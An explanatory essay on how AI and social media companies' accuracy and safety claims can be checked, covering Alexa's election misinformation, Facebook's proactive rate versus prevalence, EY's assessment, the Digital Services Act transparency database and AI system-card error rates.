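# Making AI vendors' accuracy and safety claims verifiable

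## What "we continually audit for inaccurate content" claims, and what would check it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. The companies that sell them say publicly that they test their products, that errors are getting rarer, and that they fix the mistakes they learn of. A statement that a product is accurate or safe, or that its maker does something to keep it so, is an assurance claim. Customers, regulators and journalists mostly have to take these claims on trust, because the company holds the records that would support or refute them.

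"We continually audit for inaccurate content" is a typical assurance claim. Amazon used nearly those words in October 2023, when reporters asked why Alexa described the 2020 US presidential election as "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud". The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) reports that Amazon spokeswoman Lauren Raemhild called the answers errors that were "quickly fixed when brought to our attention" and said the company continually audits and improves its systems "for detecting and blocking inaccurate content".

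### What the sentence leaves open

The word "we" could mean a team of fact-checkers, an outside contractor or a piece of software. Amazon told the Washington Post that it uses automation, trained moderators and customer feedback to moderate the answers customers contribute to Alexa. That description doesn't include the number of moderators, so it would be equally accurate for a staff of five or five hundred.

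"Continually" sets no interval, and an AI assistant can change completely between two audits. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free ChatGPT users would get a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that week, so any audit from July described the previous model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits for the leading AI developers and warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Since 2023, Amazon has rebuilt Alexa on generative AI, and it opened the new version, Alexa+, to everyone in the United States in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

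Amazon said it audits its "systems". Taken literally, engineers could do that by confirming that the filter is running and counting what it blocks, without reading a single answer that got past it. The typical version of the claim at least implies that somebody reads answers, but it doesn't specify which ones, and the choice can decide the result. When reporters asked Alexa "Who won the 2020 election?", it correctly named Joe Biden and cited Reuters, but it gave false answers when asked about fraud in the race. An auditor who asked only plain questions like the first could have passed Alexa.

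"Inaccurate" also needs a definition. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to what goes wrong when assistants answer questions about news, lists fabricated facts, answers unfaithful to their source, stale information, and mistakes of chronology, cause or scope. Alexa has made more than one of these kinds of error. *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that Alexa cited the Australian Associated Press for the statement that US drug regulators see no evidence the mpox virus exists. The news agency had published an article debunking that statement. If the grader, the person or AI model that decides whether a sampled answer is faulty, checks only whether the cited page contains the words, it could well mark the answer correct. Another answer, that Apple had removed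 the messaging app Telegram from its store, may have come from a 2018 article that was correct when it was published.

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to choose what to count. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published for GPT-5, gives error rates for real ChatGPT conversations counted in two ways. For an older model, o3, 12.7% of individual factual claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by the first count and slightly worse by the second. The gaps are small and may be noise, but a company free to pick its unit after seeing the results could truthfully call either model more accurate.

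The claim gives no error rate, so nothing the audit finds could contradict it. It also includes no duty to act on the findings. After the Washington Post contacted Amazon, Alexa stopped answering the questions the reporters had flagged but still alleged fraud in reply to others. Full Fact saw much the same pattern a year later. Its testers reported a first batch of wrong answers in October 2024, and Alexa stopped giving them. The testers then tried new questions and found five more wrong answers, again attributed to fact-checkers, which disappeared within a day of the test. Amazon explained that Alexa had taken statements out of context from articles that repeat false claims in order to debunk them. Patching one question at a time doesn't fix that fault in how the system reads its sources. Amazon also said the wrong answers had gone out "a very small number of times", but nobody can turn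 that into a rate without knowing how many times people asked.

The wording is so loose that a company could truthfully say "We continually audit for inaccurate content" if one employee read ten answers on the first Monday of each month and wrote to the engineers when something looked wrong. If 5% of its assistant's answers contained an error, and the employee picked answers at random and caught every error, all ten would be error-free in about six months out of ten. OpenAI says ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If each asked just one question a week, ChatGPT would give more than four billion answers a month.

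### Process claims and outcome claims

"We continually audit for inaccurate content" is a process claim, an assurance claim about what a company does. An outcome claim is about how the product performs, such as "fewer than 5% of factual answers contain an error". Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose a company publishes that outcome claim and the process claim "we audit every week". In spring, its staff read 2,000 randomly chosen answers a week and find errors in 8% of them, so the process claim is true and the outcome claim is false. In summer, the company installs a better model and the error rate falls to 3%. Managers then disband the audit team but leave both claims on the website. The outcome claim is now true and the process claim is false, and the company can no longer tell if the error rate rises again.

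Vendors' claims about their testing processes are easy to find. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, an institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done to keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made to the White House. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) said the company had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" on its Nova models. Google's reply mentioned "ongoing red teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, wrote that it regularly checks its models on "real-world use cases" that concern marginalized groups. None of the three gave a number of tests or a failure rate with these statements.

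OpenAI's August 2026 announcement includes an outcome claim. OpenAI reported that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer responses containing a factual error than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. This is much more informative than "we continually audit", but it is still only a relative reduction. A fall from 50% to 16% and a fall from 5% to 1.6% are both reductions of 68%, and a patient asking about drug doses would want to know which one it was.

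The technical document for the same release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), gives some details of the testing. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI model with web access graded the responses. Luna's error rates fell by over 60% on the third set and by roughly 30% on the other two, so the figure in the announcement appears to be Luna's best of the three. OpenAI also warns in the document that the values "do not reflect production prevalence", because it chose the prompts for their difficulty. The announcement has no such warning next to its percentages.

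### The same companies' terms of use

In their contracts with users, these companies promise nothing about accuracy. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company is "constantly working" to make its services more accurate, which is another process claim. Further down, in capital letters, OpenAI declines to warrant that the services will be "accurate or error free". It makes users responsible for checking what they get, and it caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over twelve months, whichever is greater. (Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.)

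Similarly, Amazon says in its *Generative AI Development Disclosure* that it trains and selects its models "to help deliver more accurate, helpful, and relevant responses", but its *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) do not guarantee that Alexa's content, including health and stock information, is accurate. Under those terms, Amazon accepts no responsibility for content that users find inaccurate and limits its total liability to fifty dollars.

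A disclaimer does not refute an assurance claim, because every assistant makes errors and a careful lawyer would refuse to warrant the accuracy of even a very good one. But it leaves a user who gets a wrong answer with no promised error rate to hold the company to. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a commentator, Leong, who reads OpenAI's clause on legal and medical advice as an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied on X that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice.

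For anyone who wants to check OpenAI's claims, its ban on extracting output "automatically or programmatically" matters more than the warranties. A researcher who put 5,000 questions to ChatGPT by script and saved the replies would break the contract. Developers can reach OpenAI's models through a separate channel, under business terms, but OpenAI announced that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol would be available only in ChatGPT's chat, so a test through the developers' channel would measure a different model. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that their strictness varied substantially.

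### What a check needs

Testing an outcome claim requires knowing the prevalence of errors, which is the share of all answers that contain one. Nobody can grade billions of answers, so the estimate has to come from a random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of being included. If a company randomly draws 1,000 of last month's factual answers and finds errors in 50, prevalence is about 5%, and probably between 4% and 6.5%. If the 1,000 answers were instead ones that customers had complained about, finding 50 errors would not show how common errors are in the rest.

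The estimated error rate depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader who misses half of all errors and never flags a correct answer will report a true error rate of 10% as 5%. The audit should also count refusals separately, because an assistant that declines every hard question, as Alexa did with the flagged ones, will have a low error rate but be of little use.

A company that assesses its own claims has a stake in the result. OpenAI's August figures are a self-assessment because its own staff chose the prompts, the grading model and the numbers to put in the announcement. In a third-party audit, an outsider judges the claim against audit criteria fixed beforehand, such as "a factual answer is faulty if a reliable source contradicts any statement in it". Brundage and colleagues want such audits so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a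 poor record in other industries. They also observe that developers who let outsiders assess their systems can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers therefore can't conclude much from an outsider's report until they know the terms under which it was produced.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, defines two levels of confidence an auditor can express. For limited assurance, the auditor does a modest amount of checking and reports that nothing suggested the claim was wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is the higher level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is right. To give limited assurance on the claim "we audit every week", the auditor might interview the head of the audit team and look at a few of its reports. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor might pick weeks at random from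 the whole year, ask for each week's records, and regrade some of the same answers. Brundage and colleagues propose their own scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers.

What outsiders can check depends on their access. The reporters and fact-checkers who caught Alexa's errors had black-box access, meaning they could ask questions and read the answers. This can prove that a wrong answer exists and show whether it goes away after a complaint. It can't show how common wrong answers are, because testers choose their own questions and don't see what everyone else asked. Finding no errors is also only weak evidence of accuracy. OpenAI can run far more tests than a newspaper can, yet it acknowledges in a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that in its own alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

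Inside access means access to non-public material such as logs, internal tests, documents and staff. An auditor with the logs can draw a random sample of real answers. An auditor who also has the audit team's records can find out how many answers the team checked each month, which the word "continually" doesn't specify.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test in "we continually audit for inaccurate content" |
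|---|---|
| Error rates the company publishes | How common "inaccurate content" is, if the company discloses its sample, definition and grader |
| Black-box tests by outsiders | Whether particular wrong answers occur, and whether they stop after a report |
| Audits required by law, such as the yearly ones under the EU's Digital Services Act | "Audit" and "continually", where a legal duty covers them |
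| Evaluators with inside access | Who "we" are, which answers they read and how often |
| Court and regulator cases | What the company knew and did, where a judge or regulator can demand documents |
| Statistical and cryptographic checks | Whether a published error rate follows from the sample the company says it drew |

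## Numbers social media platforms publish about themselves

Since 2010, search and social media companies have published figures about their own services in recurring public reports, usually called transparency reports. Some policy proposals would have AI companies do the same. The first transparency reports were about governments. Yahoo had handed user data to the Chinese government, and two dissidents, Wang Xiaoning and Shi Tao, went to prison. According to a consultation report by the Santa Clara Principles coalition, a group of digital rights organizations, anger over the case led to the Global Network Initiative, which holds technology companies to principles that include public transparency.

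Google launched its Government Requests tool in April 2010. The tool showed how many requests for user data and content removal Google had received from each country's authorities in the second half of 2009. Google announced it in *Greater transparency around government* (2010) and promised new data every six months. Google also gave the number of removal requests it had not complied with, but did not yet have that figure for user data requests. Facebook followed with its own report on government requests in August 2013.

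Governments can partly check a platform's count of the requests they send. If a ministry sent 300 requests and Google reported 200, somebody at the ministry could notice. Platforms later began to count their own decisions to remove posts, and no outside party can check those counts in the same way, because each user knows only about their own removed posts.

YouTube published the first of those counts in April 2018, and Facebook followed on 15 May. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Facebook's report covered October 2017 to March 2018 and six kinds of content: graphic violence, nudity and sexual activity, terrorist propaganda, hate speech, spam and fake accounts. Rosen (2018) wrote in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* that readers could use the numbers to "judge our performance" for themselves.

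### The Santa Clara Principles

In the same month, a small group of academics, lawyers and activists published a standard for such reports, the Santa Clara Principles, named after the California city where they had first met. The 2018 version has three parts: numbers, notice and appeal.

Under "numbers", a company should publish the number of posts and accounts flagged by people or software, posts removed, and accounts suspended. It should break these counts down by the rule broken, the format (such as text, image or video), the source of the flag, and the locations of the people who flagged and the people affected. It should release the data regularly, ideally every quarter, in a machine-readable format that anyone may reuse.

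Under "notice", a company that removes a post should tell the user which post it was, which clause of the rules it broke, how the company found it and how to appeal. Under "appeal", a person who had no part in the first decision should review the case, consider any new information from the user, and explain the result.

Twelve large companies, including Apple, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles in 2019. By the coalition's own count, only Reddit implemented them in full. The Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* therefore asks endorsers of the newer version to publish a plan with target dates and report progress twice a year.

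That newer version came out in 2021, after a consultation that drew nearly thirty detailed submissions from about eighteen countries. The revised Santa Clara Principles cover more kinds of enforcement, including downranking, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The coalition added five general principles, on human rights and due process, understandable rules, knowledge of local languages and cultures, state involvement, and the integrity of moderation systems. It also asked for many more numbers:

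- appeals, and how many succeeded
- posts the company restored without an appeal after noticing its own mistake
- demands from governments, with the name of the authority and the legal basis
- flags that came from bots
- accuracy rates of automated tools, by language and type of content

The coalition left out the time a platform takes to remove a post because it feared that pressure for speed would lead to more wrongful removals.

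Neither version includes a way to check the figures. In 2021 the coalition encouraged companies to share data about accuracy and to open their systems to "periodic external auditing", but it did not name an auditor or set audit criteria. During the consultation, InternetLab, a Brazilian research group, had suggested a more testable method, which was to give the same sample of posts to human moderators and to the software and publish a comparison of the results. In the final text, the coalition asks for accuracy rates but does not prescribe that or any other method.

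The Principles' drafters worried mainly about platforms silencing people, so nearly every number they asked for concerns posts that somebody flagged or a platform acted on. A company could comply fully without telling readers how much hate speech it had missed.

### Proactive rate and prevalence

Facebook's proactive rate, one of its headline figures, seemed to fill that gap. It is the share of removed hate speech that the company's own systems found before any user reported it. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gives a rate of 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017 and about 95% three years later. By October 2021 the rate was above 97%.

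The 97% is a share of the hate speech posts Facebook removed and leaves out the ones it missed, so it doesn't show that Facebook catches 97% of hate speech, though it is easy to read that way. Even a specialist organization, the Anti-Defamation League, appears to have made this mistake. When the first report put the rate at 38%, ADL (2018) responded that Facebook's technology had flagged "just 38 percent of hate speech".

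Frances Haugen, a data scientist, copied tens of thousands of internal Facebook documents before she left the company in May 2021. Some contained estimates of the missing number, the share of harmful content that Facebook acted on. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, one internal study put that share at about 2% for hate speech. Another document estimated that Facebook deleted under 5% of all hate speech posted and described even that figure as optimistic. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a third document, from 2021, which estimated that Facebook acted on "as little as 3-5%" of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

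For example, users of a hypothetical platform post 100,000 pieces of hate speech in one month, and the platform removes 4,000 of them. Its software found 3,880 of those before users reported them, and users reported the other 120. All posts on the platform get one billion views that month, including 500,000 views of hate speech.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 3,880 of 4,000 removed posts | 97% |
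| Share of hate speech removed | 4,000 of 100,000 hateful posts | 4% |
| Prevalence | 500,000 of 1 billion views | 0.05% |

All three results are correct, and the platform can choose which one to put in a press release. It can also raise the first, its proactive rate, without catching more hateful posts. If it hides the "report" button two menus deep and removals that begin with a user's report fall from 120 to 40, it removes 80 fewer hateful posts, and its proactive rate rises to 99%.

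Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform, but its own engineers have doubts*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes documents from about 2019. According to these documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal reported that this inflated the apparent success of Facebook's AI in its public statistics.

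The leaked percentages also need care because two accounts describe them differently. In the Journal's account, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the *views* of hate speech. In Haugen's complaint, the 2% is a share of the hate speech itself. Both accounts quote the same sentence about the difficulty of getting beyond 10–20%, so they probably draw on one document. The two shares could differ greatly if a few posts get most of the views. A Facebook spokesman objected, in an article that Daily Maverick carried, that the few-percent figure left out posts the company had demoted and posts it took down after human review. The estimates are therefore good evidence that Facebook's automated systems removed very little hate speech, but weaker evidence about Facebook's efforts against hate speech as a whole.

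Facebook's main reply was *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, by its vice president of integrity (Rosen, 2021). Rosen denied that the company misrepresented its progress and said critics were misconstruing the proactive rate. He conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked readers to look at prevalence, which was about 0.05%, or five views of hate speech in every 10,000. Seven months later, Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, still described the proactive rate in a formal report as an indicator of how effectively it detected violations. Meta still publishes the rate next to prevalence on the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

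### For and against prevalence

To estimate prevalence, Meta draws a sample of content views, and reviewers label what was on the screen. At least two people look at each item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Hate speech is so rare that 10,000 views drawn purely at random would contain about five cases, so Meta can also divide the views into groups and sample some groups more heavily, a method called stratified sampling. For still rarer violations such as terrorist propaganda, it publishes only an upper limit ("at most 0.05%").

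Rosen's case for this measure is strong. The sample includes posts that the software missed and nobody reported. The measure gives most weight to posts that many people see, which probably do most of the harm. It also reflects demotion, which a count of removals leaves out. If Facebook isn't sure enough to delete a post but shows it to a tenth as many people, prevalence falls. Facebook also couldn't improve the figure by hiding the report button.

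The Integrity Institute, a nonprofit whose members have worked on platforms' safety teams, objects that prevalence doesn't show total exposure. On the invented platform, 0.05% meant 500,000 views of hate speech. If the platform grew to two billion views a month and views of hate speech rose to 800,000, prevalence would fall to 0.04%. A company would report that as a 20% improvement, even though views of hate speech had risen 60%. Meta's enforcement report has no figure for total views, so outsiders can't convert its percentages into numbers of views.

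A single average also hides who sees the content. Half a million views could be 500,000 people who each saw one hateful post or 5,000 people who each saw a hundred. A worldwide prevalence of 0.05% can also coexist with a much higher figure in a particular country or language. One internal study in Haugen's complaints described the rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan as "worryingly low", and another document attributed unflagged anti-Muslim content to a lack of detection software for Hindi and Bengali.

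Prevalence also depends on the company's own rules. If Meta narrows its definition of hate speech, prevalence falls even though users see the same posts. In January 2025 Meta loosened these rules and renamed them "hateful conduct", so figures from before and after that date don't measure quite the same thing.

None of these objections justifies going back to the proactive rate. Meta could answer the first by reporting total views beside the percentage, and the others by publishing results by country and recalculating old samples under new rules.

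### Reviews and failures at Facebook

Facebook had already heard much of this from advisers it appointed. In 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics led by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, to judge whether its enforcement metrics were accurate and meaningful. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they started, so the payment couldn't depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019).

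The group reported in May 2019. According to Plumb's summary for Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), it found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way authorities measure crime. It also found Facebook's internal check on its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described", which the group couldn't confirm. Although it saw confidential descriptions and detailed breakdowns of the counts and could question the engineers, it "did not audit the underlying data", as Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) acknowledges.

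The group's 15 recommendations included publishing the number of posts Facebook acted on as a proportion of all estimated violating content, a figure that Haugen's documents later supplied. Facebook replied that this would need an entirely new labeling effort, and it gave the underlying count low priority. The count is also hard to estimate, because Facebook samples views, and a post with a million views is far more likely to appear in the sample than a post with ten. To estimate the number of posts, a statistician has to weight each sampled post by the inverse of its views. In a sample of 100,000 views out of a billion, each sampled view represents 10,000 views. Each sampled view of a hateful post with a million views then adds 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or a hundredth of a post, to the estimate, while each sampled view of one with ten views adds 1,000 posts. The estimate can therefore change greatly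 depending on whether a single obscure post lands in the sample. Posts that nobody viewed never appear in it, and posts that Facebook removes quickly may not either.

A precise public figure would have been expensive to produce. But Facebook's engineers were writing down rough estimates for internal use in the middle of the same year. Even with a wide margin of error, readers would have learned far more about missed hate speech from such an estimate than from the proactive rate.

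The group also recommended that Facebook publish accuracy rates for its decisions. Facebook answered that accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about many posts. In May 2022, three years later, it committed to measuring and reporting accuracy.

On 18 August 2021, Facebook published a report on the posts, links and pages that Americans had viewed most in the second quarter, most of them innocuous. Two days later, the New York Times reported that Facebook had prepared a first-quarter version and held it back. The most-viewed link in that version was a news story about a Florida doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination, and executives had worried about how that would look. Facebook said it had wanted to make fixes first, and released the first-quarter report the next day. Until the leak, readers of the published report had no way to know about the earlier one. A company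 that decides each quarter whether to publish can skip the embarrassing quarters, even if every figure it releases is correct.

In September, Facebook apologized to academics who had received its data through Social Science One, a research-access program. The dataset recorded how people interacted with links, and the researchers understood it to cover all American users. It left out about half of them, those whose political leanings Facebook hadn't been able to infer. Anyone who used it to study how misinformation spreads in the United States had been working with an unusually political half of the population. Facebook blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found it by comparing the dataset with the report on widely viewed posts from August, which he could do only because Facebook had published two sets of figures that should have agreed.

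Meta's (2023) timeline of its transparency work includes neither episode. It does include an assessment by the accounting firm EY that Facebook promised in August 2020 and published in May 2022. Rosen cited the planned audit to defend Facebook's numbers in October 2021, when EY was only beginning its tests.

### What EY examined

EY's work was much closer to a real audit than the advisory group's. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and interviewed staff, and had access to dozens of employees and whatever data it requested, according to Sarang in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. It examined the internal controls as of 31 December 2021 and the figures for the last quarter of that year to a standard of reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance. Its opinion, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation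 and Reporting* (2022), was favorable on both the controls and the figures.

The controls mostly covered arithmetic and data handling. Meta (2022) describes one in which the company computes metrics at least twice, once in its measurement systems and once with separate scripts, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. This would catch a programming error or a lost batch of data.

A recalculation wouldn't catch a labeling error, since it starts from the same labels as the original. EY explicitly gave no opinion on how Meta identifies, labels or acts on violating content. It also gave none on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling and its two reviewers per item. For that quarter, Meta reported that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. If the reviewers had missed half the hate speech in the sample and made no other mistakes, the true figure would have been 0.04%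 to 0.06%, and EY's opinion would have been just as favorable.

The spam figures are another example. Facebook acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam that quarter and restored 54.1 million pieces it had earlier taken down, although users appealed only about 21,600 times. EY's opinion supports these counts as fair. EY did not examine labeling, so it did not assess how many other removals were mistakes that nobody noticed.

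Meta also wrote the definitions that EY used to judge the metrics. EY cautioned that different but acceptable measurement techniques "can result in materially different measurements". An auditor who accepts the company's definition of the proactive rate can confirm that 95.9% is the correct result for hate speech on Facebook without assessing whether the rate is a useful measure.

Sarang introduced the results by saying that "no company should grade its own homework". EY checked Meta's calculations, but Meta still judged the posts itself. Checking the calculations would be nearly enough for a count of government requests, but a prevalence figure depends on thousands of human judgments. To test it, EY would have needed to have its own reviewers label some of the sampled posts.

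### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* had advised governments not to turn the principles into law, because mandates could be too expensive for small companies and could give governments a pretext to restrict speech. The European Union nevertheless made several similar duties compulsory in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. The strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

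A platform that removes or demotes a post must send the user a statement of reasons, similar to the "notice" in the Santa Clara Principles. Since September 2023, very large platforms have had to file each statement, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission. The requirement was extended to other platforms, except small firms, in February 2024. Outsiders can see an entry for each decision rather than one total per quarter. Each entry gives the type of content, the restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software found the post or made the decision.

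This much detail makes contradictions visible. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days with the same platforms' transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, was the worst of the eight. They partly blamed the database, whose fields didn't suit everything the platforms had to report.

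Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the structure left platforms too much discretion. For example, a platform can base nearly every decision on its own terms of service and so avoid saying whether a post was illegal. If two platforms file the same kind of post under different headings, a comparison between them reflects how they file posts as much as how they moderate them.

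Even if platforms filed better reports, the database would still have two limits. It doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a decision was right. It also has no entries for harmful posts that a platform took no action on, so it can't be used to calculate how common such posts are or what share of hate speech was removed.

The DSA also requires periodic transparency reports, and at first each company chose its own layout and categories. One might count "hate speech" while another counted "hateful and abusive behavior" over a different period and published the figures in a PDF. The Commission therefore adopted a common template. Platforms have had to use it to collect their data since 1 July 2025, and the first harmonized reports were due in early 2026. Very large services report every six months and most others once a year.

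With the template, a researcher can compare two very large platforms over the same half-year, using the same categories for orders from national authorities, notices from users, removals on the platform's own initiative, complaints and reversed decisions. The categories also follow those of the database, which makes it easier to repeat the cross-check that Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci had to do by hand.

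Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated tools are. The moderator counts should be fairly comparable across platforms, but the error rates are harder to interpret because the law doesn't prescribe how to measure them. One platform could have a second team relabel a random sample of automated removals, while another could count only the removals that users appealed and won. If 10% of each platform's automated removals are wrong, but users appeal only one in ten of those and win every time, the first platform will report an error rate of about 10% and the second 1%.

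## Numbers AI companies publish about their assistants

Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so outsiders see few of its wrong or harmful answers, whereas researchers who doubted Facebook's figures could at least look at public posts. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the debate about AI's harms was taking place in "a data vacuum". Nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose themselves, or how often they got a wrong answer.

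### Two proposals for AI transparency reports

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each type of harmful output, a company would define the type, explain how it detects it, and report how often it occurred during the reporting period. If users had caused the output by breaking the terms of service, the company would describe its enforcement and analyze whether that works. It would also describe its safety filters and other precautions and analyze whether they work.

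The reports would cover wrong advice that users rely on and uses that hurt other people, such as deepfakes. They would also cover harmful output that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person. An entry on medical advice might state that doctors read 2,000 randomly chosen medical answers and found 3% of them wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this is affordable because a small sample is enough to estimate a frequency. Software could pick out the medical conversations, so a doctor would read only those. This works for common faults but not for rare ones such as defamation, where a random sample has the same problem as Meta's samples of hate speech. For rare faults, the company has to use software to search for suspicious answers, and its figure will leave out any faults the software misses.

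They expected companies to object to the cost of hiring experts, the embarrassment of bad results and the risk of helping competitors. They thought the cost was justified, and replied to the objection about embarrassment that the reports are meant to let people assess how well companies are doing.

Both men also contributed to a broader proposal. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, drew six design principles from the history of platform reporting. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.) They found three of the principles in the better platform reports:

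- centralization: all the information is in one place
- structure: the report answers set questions under set headings
- contextualization: the company explains what its terms mean, such as who counts as a "user"

Platforms had generally neglected the other three:

- independent specification: somebody other than the company decides what goes in
- standardization: every company reports the same items in the same form
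- methodologies: the company explains how it calculated each statistic

Bommasani and colleagues proposed 100 items for companies to report, from training data and computing power to the effects of a model's use. They knew that outsiders could rarely validate platforms' figures, and they warned that transparency can be "performative and unverifiable". Yet none of their six principles requires a company to let anyone check its numbers. A company could follow all six and clearly explain how to calculate an error rate, but still publish the wrong figure.

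### Scores on difficult prompts

AI developers publish most of their figures about their models' behavior in system cards, technical documents that accompany a new model or major update. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards and addenda for language, image, voice and cybersecurity models.

Many of the safety scores in these cards, like the factual error rates for GPT-5.6, come from prompts that OpenAI chose because they are hard. Its models had scored almost perfectly on earlier tests, so those tests no longer showed whether a new model was better. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI says it ran its harmful-content tests without the extra filters that protect users of the finished product. Both choices probably make the published error rates higher than the rates users experience.

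The way OpenAI picks hard prompts can also exaggerate its progress. Suppose an old model and a new model are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. The company collects 1,000 prompts on which the old model failed and gives them to both. The new model scores about 90%, while the old one scores 0% if it repeats its mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in the Astra card, where two earlier models did worse on one set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI says this "is expected" because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

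Test results can also differ from live results. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said it saw no such increase in poor responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and that it would investigate the difference. It gave no rates for the live trial, so readers couldn't judge whether it was large enough to detect a problem.

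Readers may also see a headline number without a description of the test behind it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". A rate of 4.2% would be impressive if the questions were chosen because earlier models got them wrong, but worrying if they were as easy as asking for today's date.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page launched in May 2025, put results for several models side by side. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that regular updates were expected. At launch, the hub covered four types of laboratory test: harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, factual errors, and conflicting instructions. One factual test, SimpleQA, consists of about 4,000 questions with short answers. The models had to answer without searching the web, although ChatGPT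 can search.

Outsiders could repeat some of these evaluations, because at least one, StrongReject, comes from the academic literature. It measures a model's resistance to common attacks. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and it described the hub as showing only "a subset" of its safety evaluations.

A company can also be selective about which versions of a model it reports on, as Facebook was about its quarterly reports. Suppose it trains ten versions, all with a true error rate of 10%, and tests each on 500 random questions. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically show an error rate of about 8%. If the company releases that version and publishes only its score, readers will see an improvement of two percentage points that doesn't exist. On 500 new questions, that version's error rate would probably be about 10%.

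### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI has sometimes published figures much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. Its chart of factual errors in real ChatGPT traffic also covered GPT-5's new default model. OpenAI found that 9.6% of the new model's factual claims were incorrect, about a quarter less than GPT-4o's share. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell further, by more than 40%, to 11.6%. Part of that second drop may have come from shorter answers, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The new model made 5.9 correct claims per response, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

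These are outcome claims with a usable denominator, and an ordinary user can understand that about one response in nine had a major error. A year later, in the August 2026 card, OpenAI gave factual error rates only for its three sets of challenging prompts, so nobody can use them to work out whether the one-in-nine rate had fallen.

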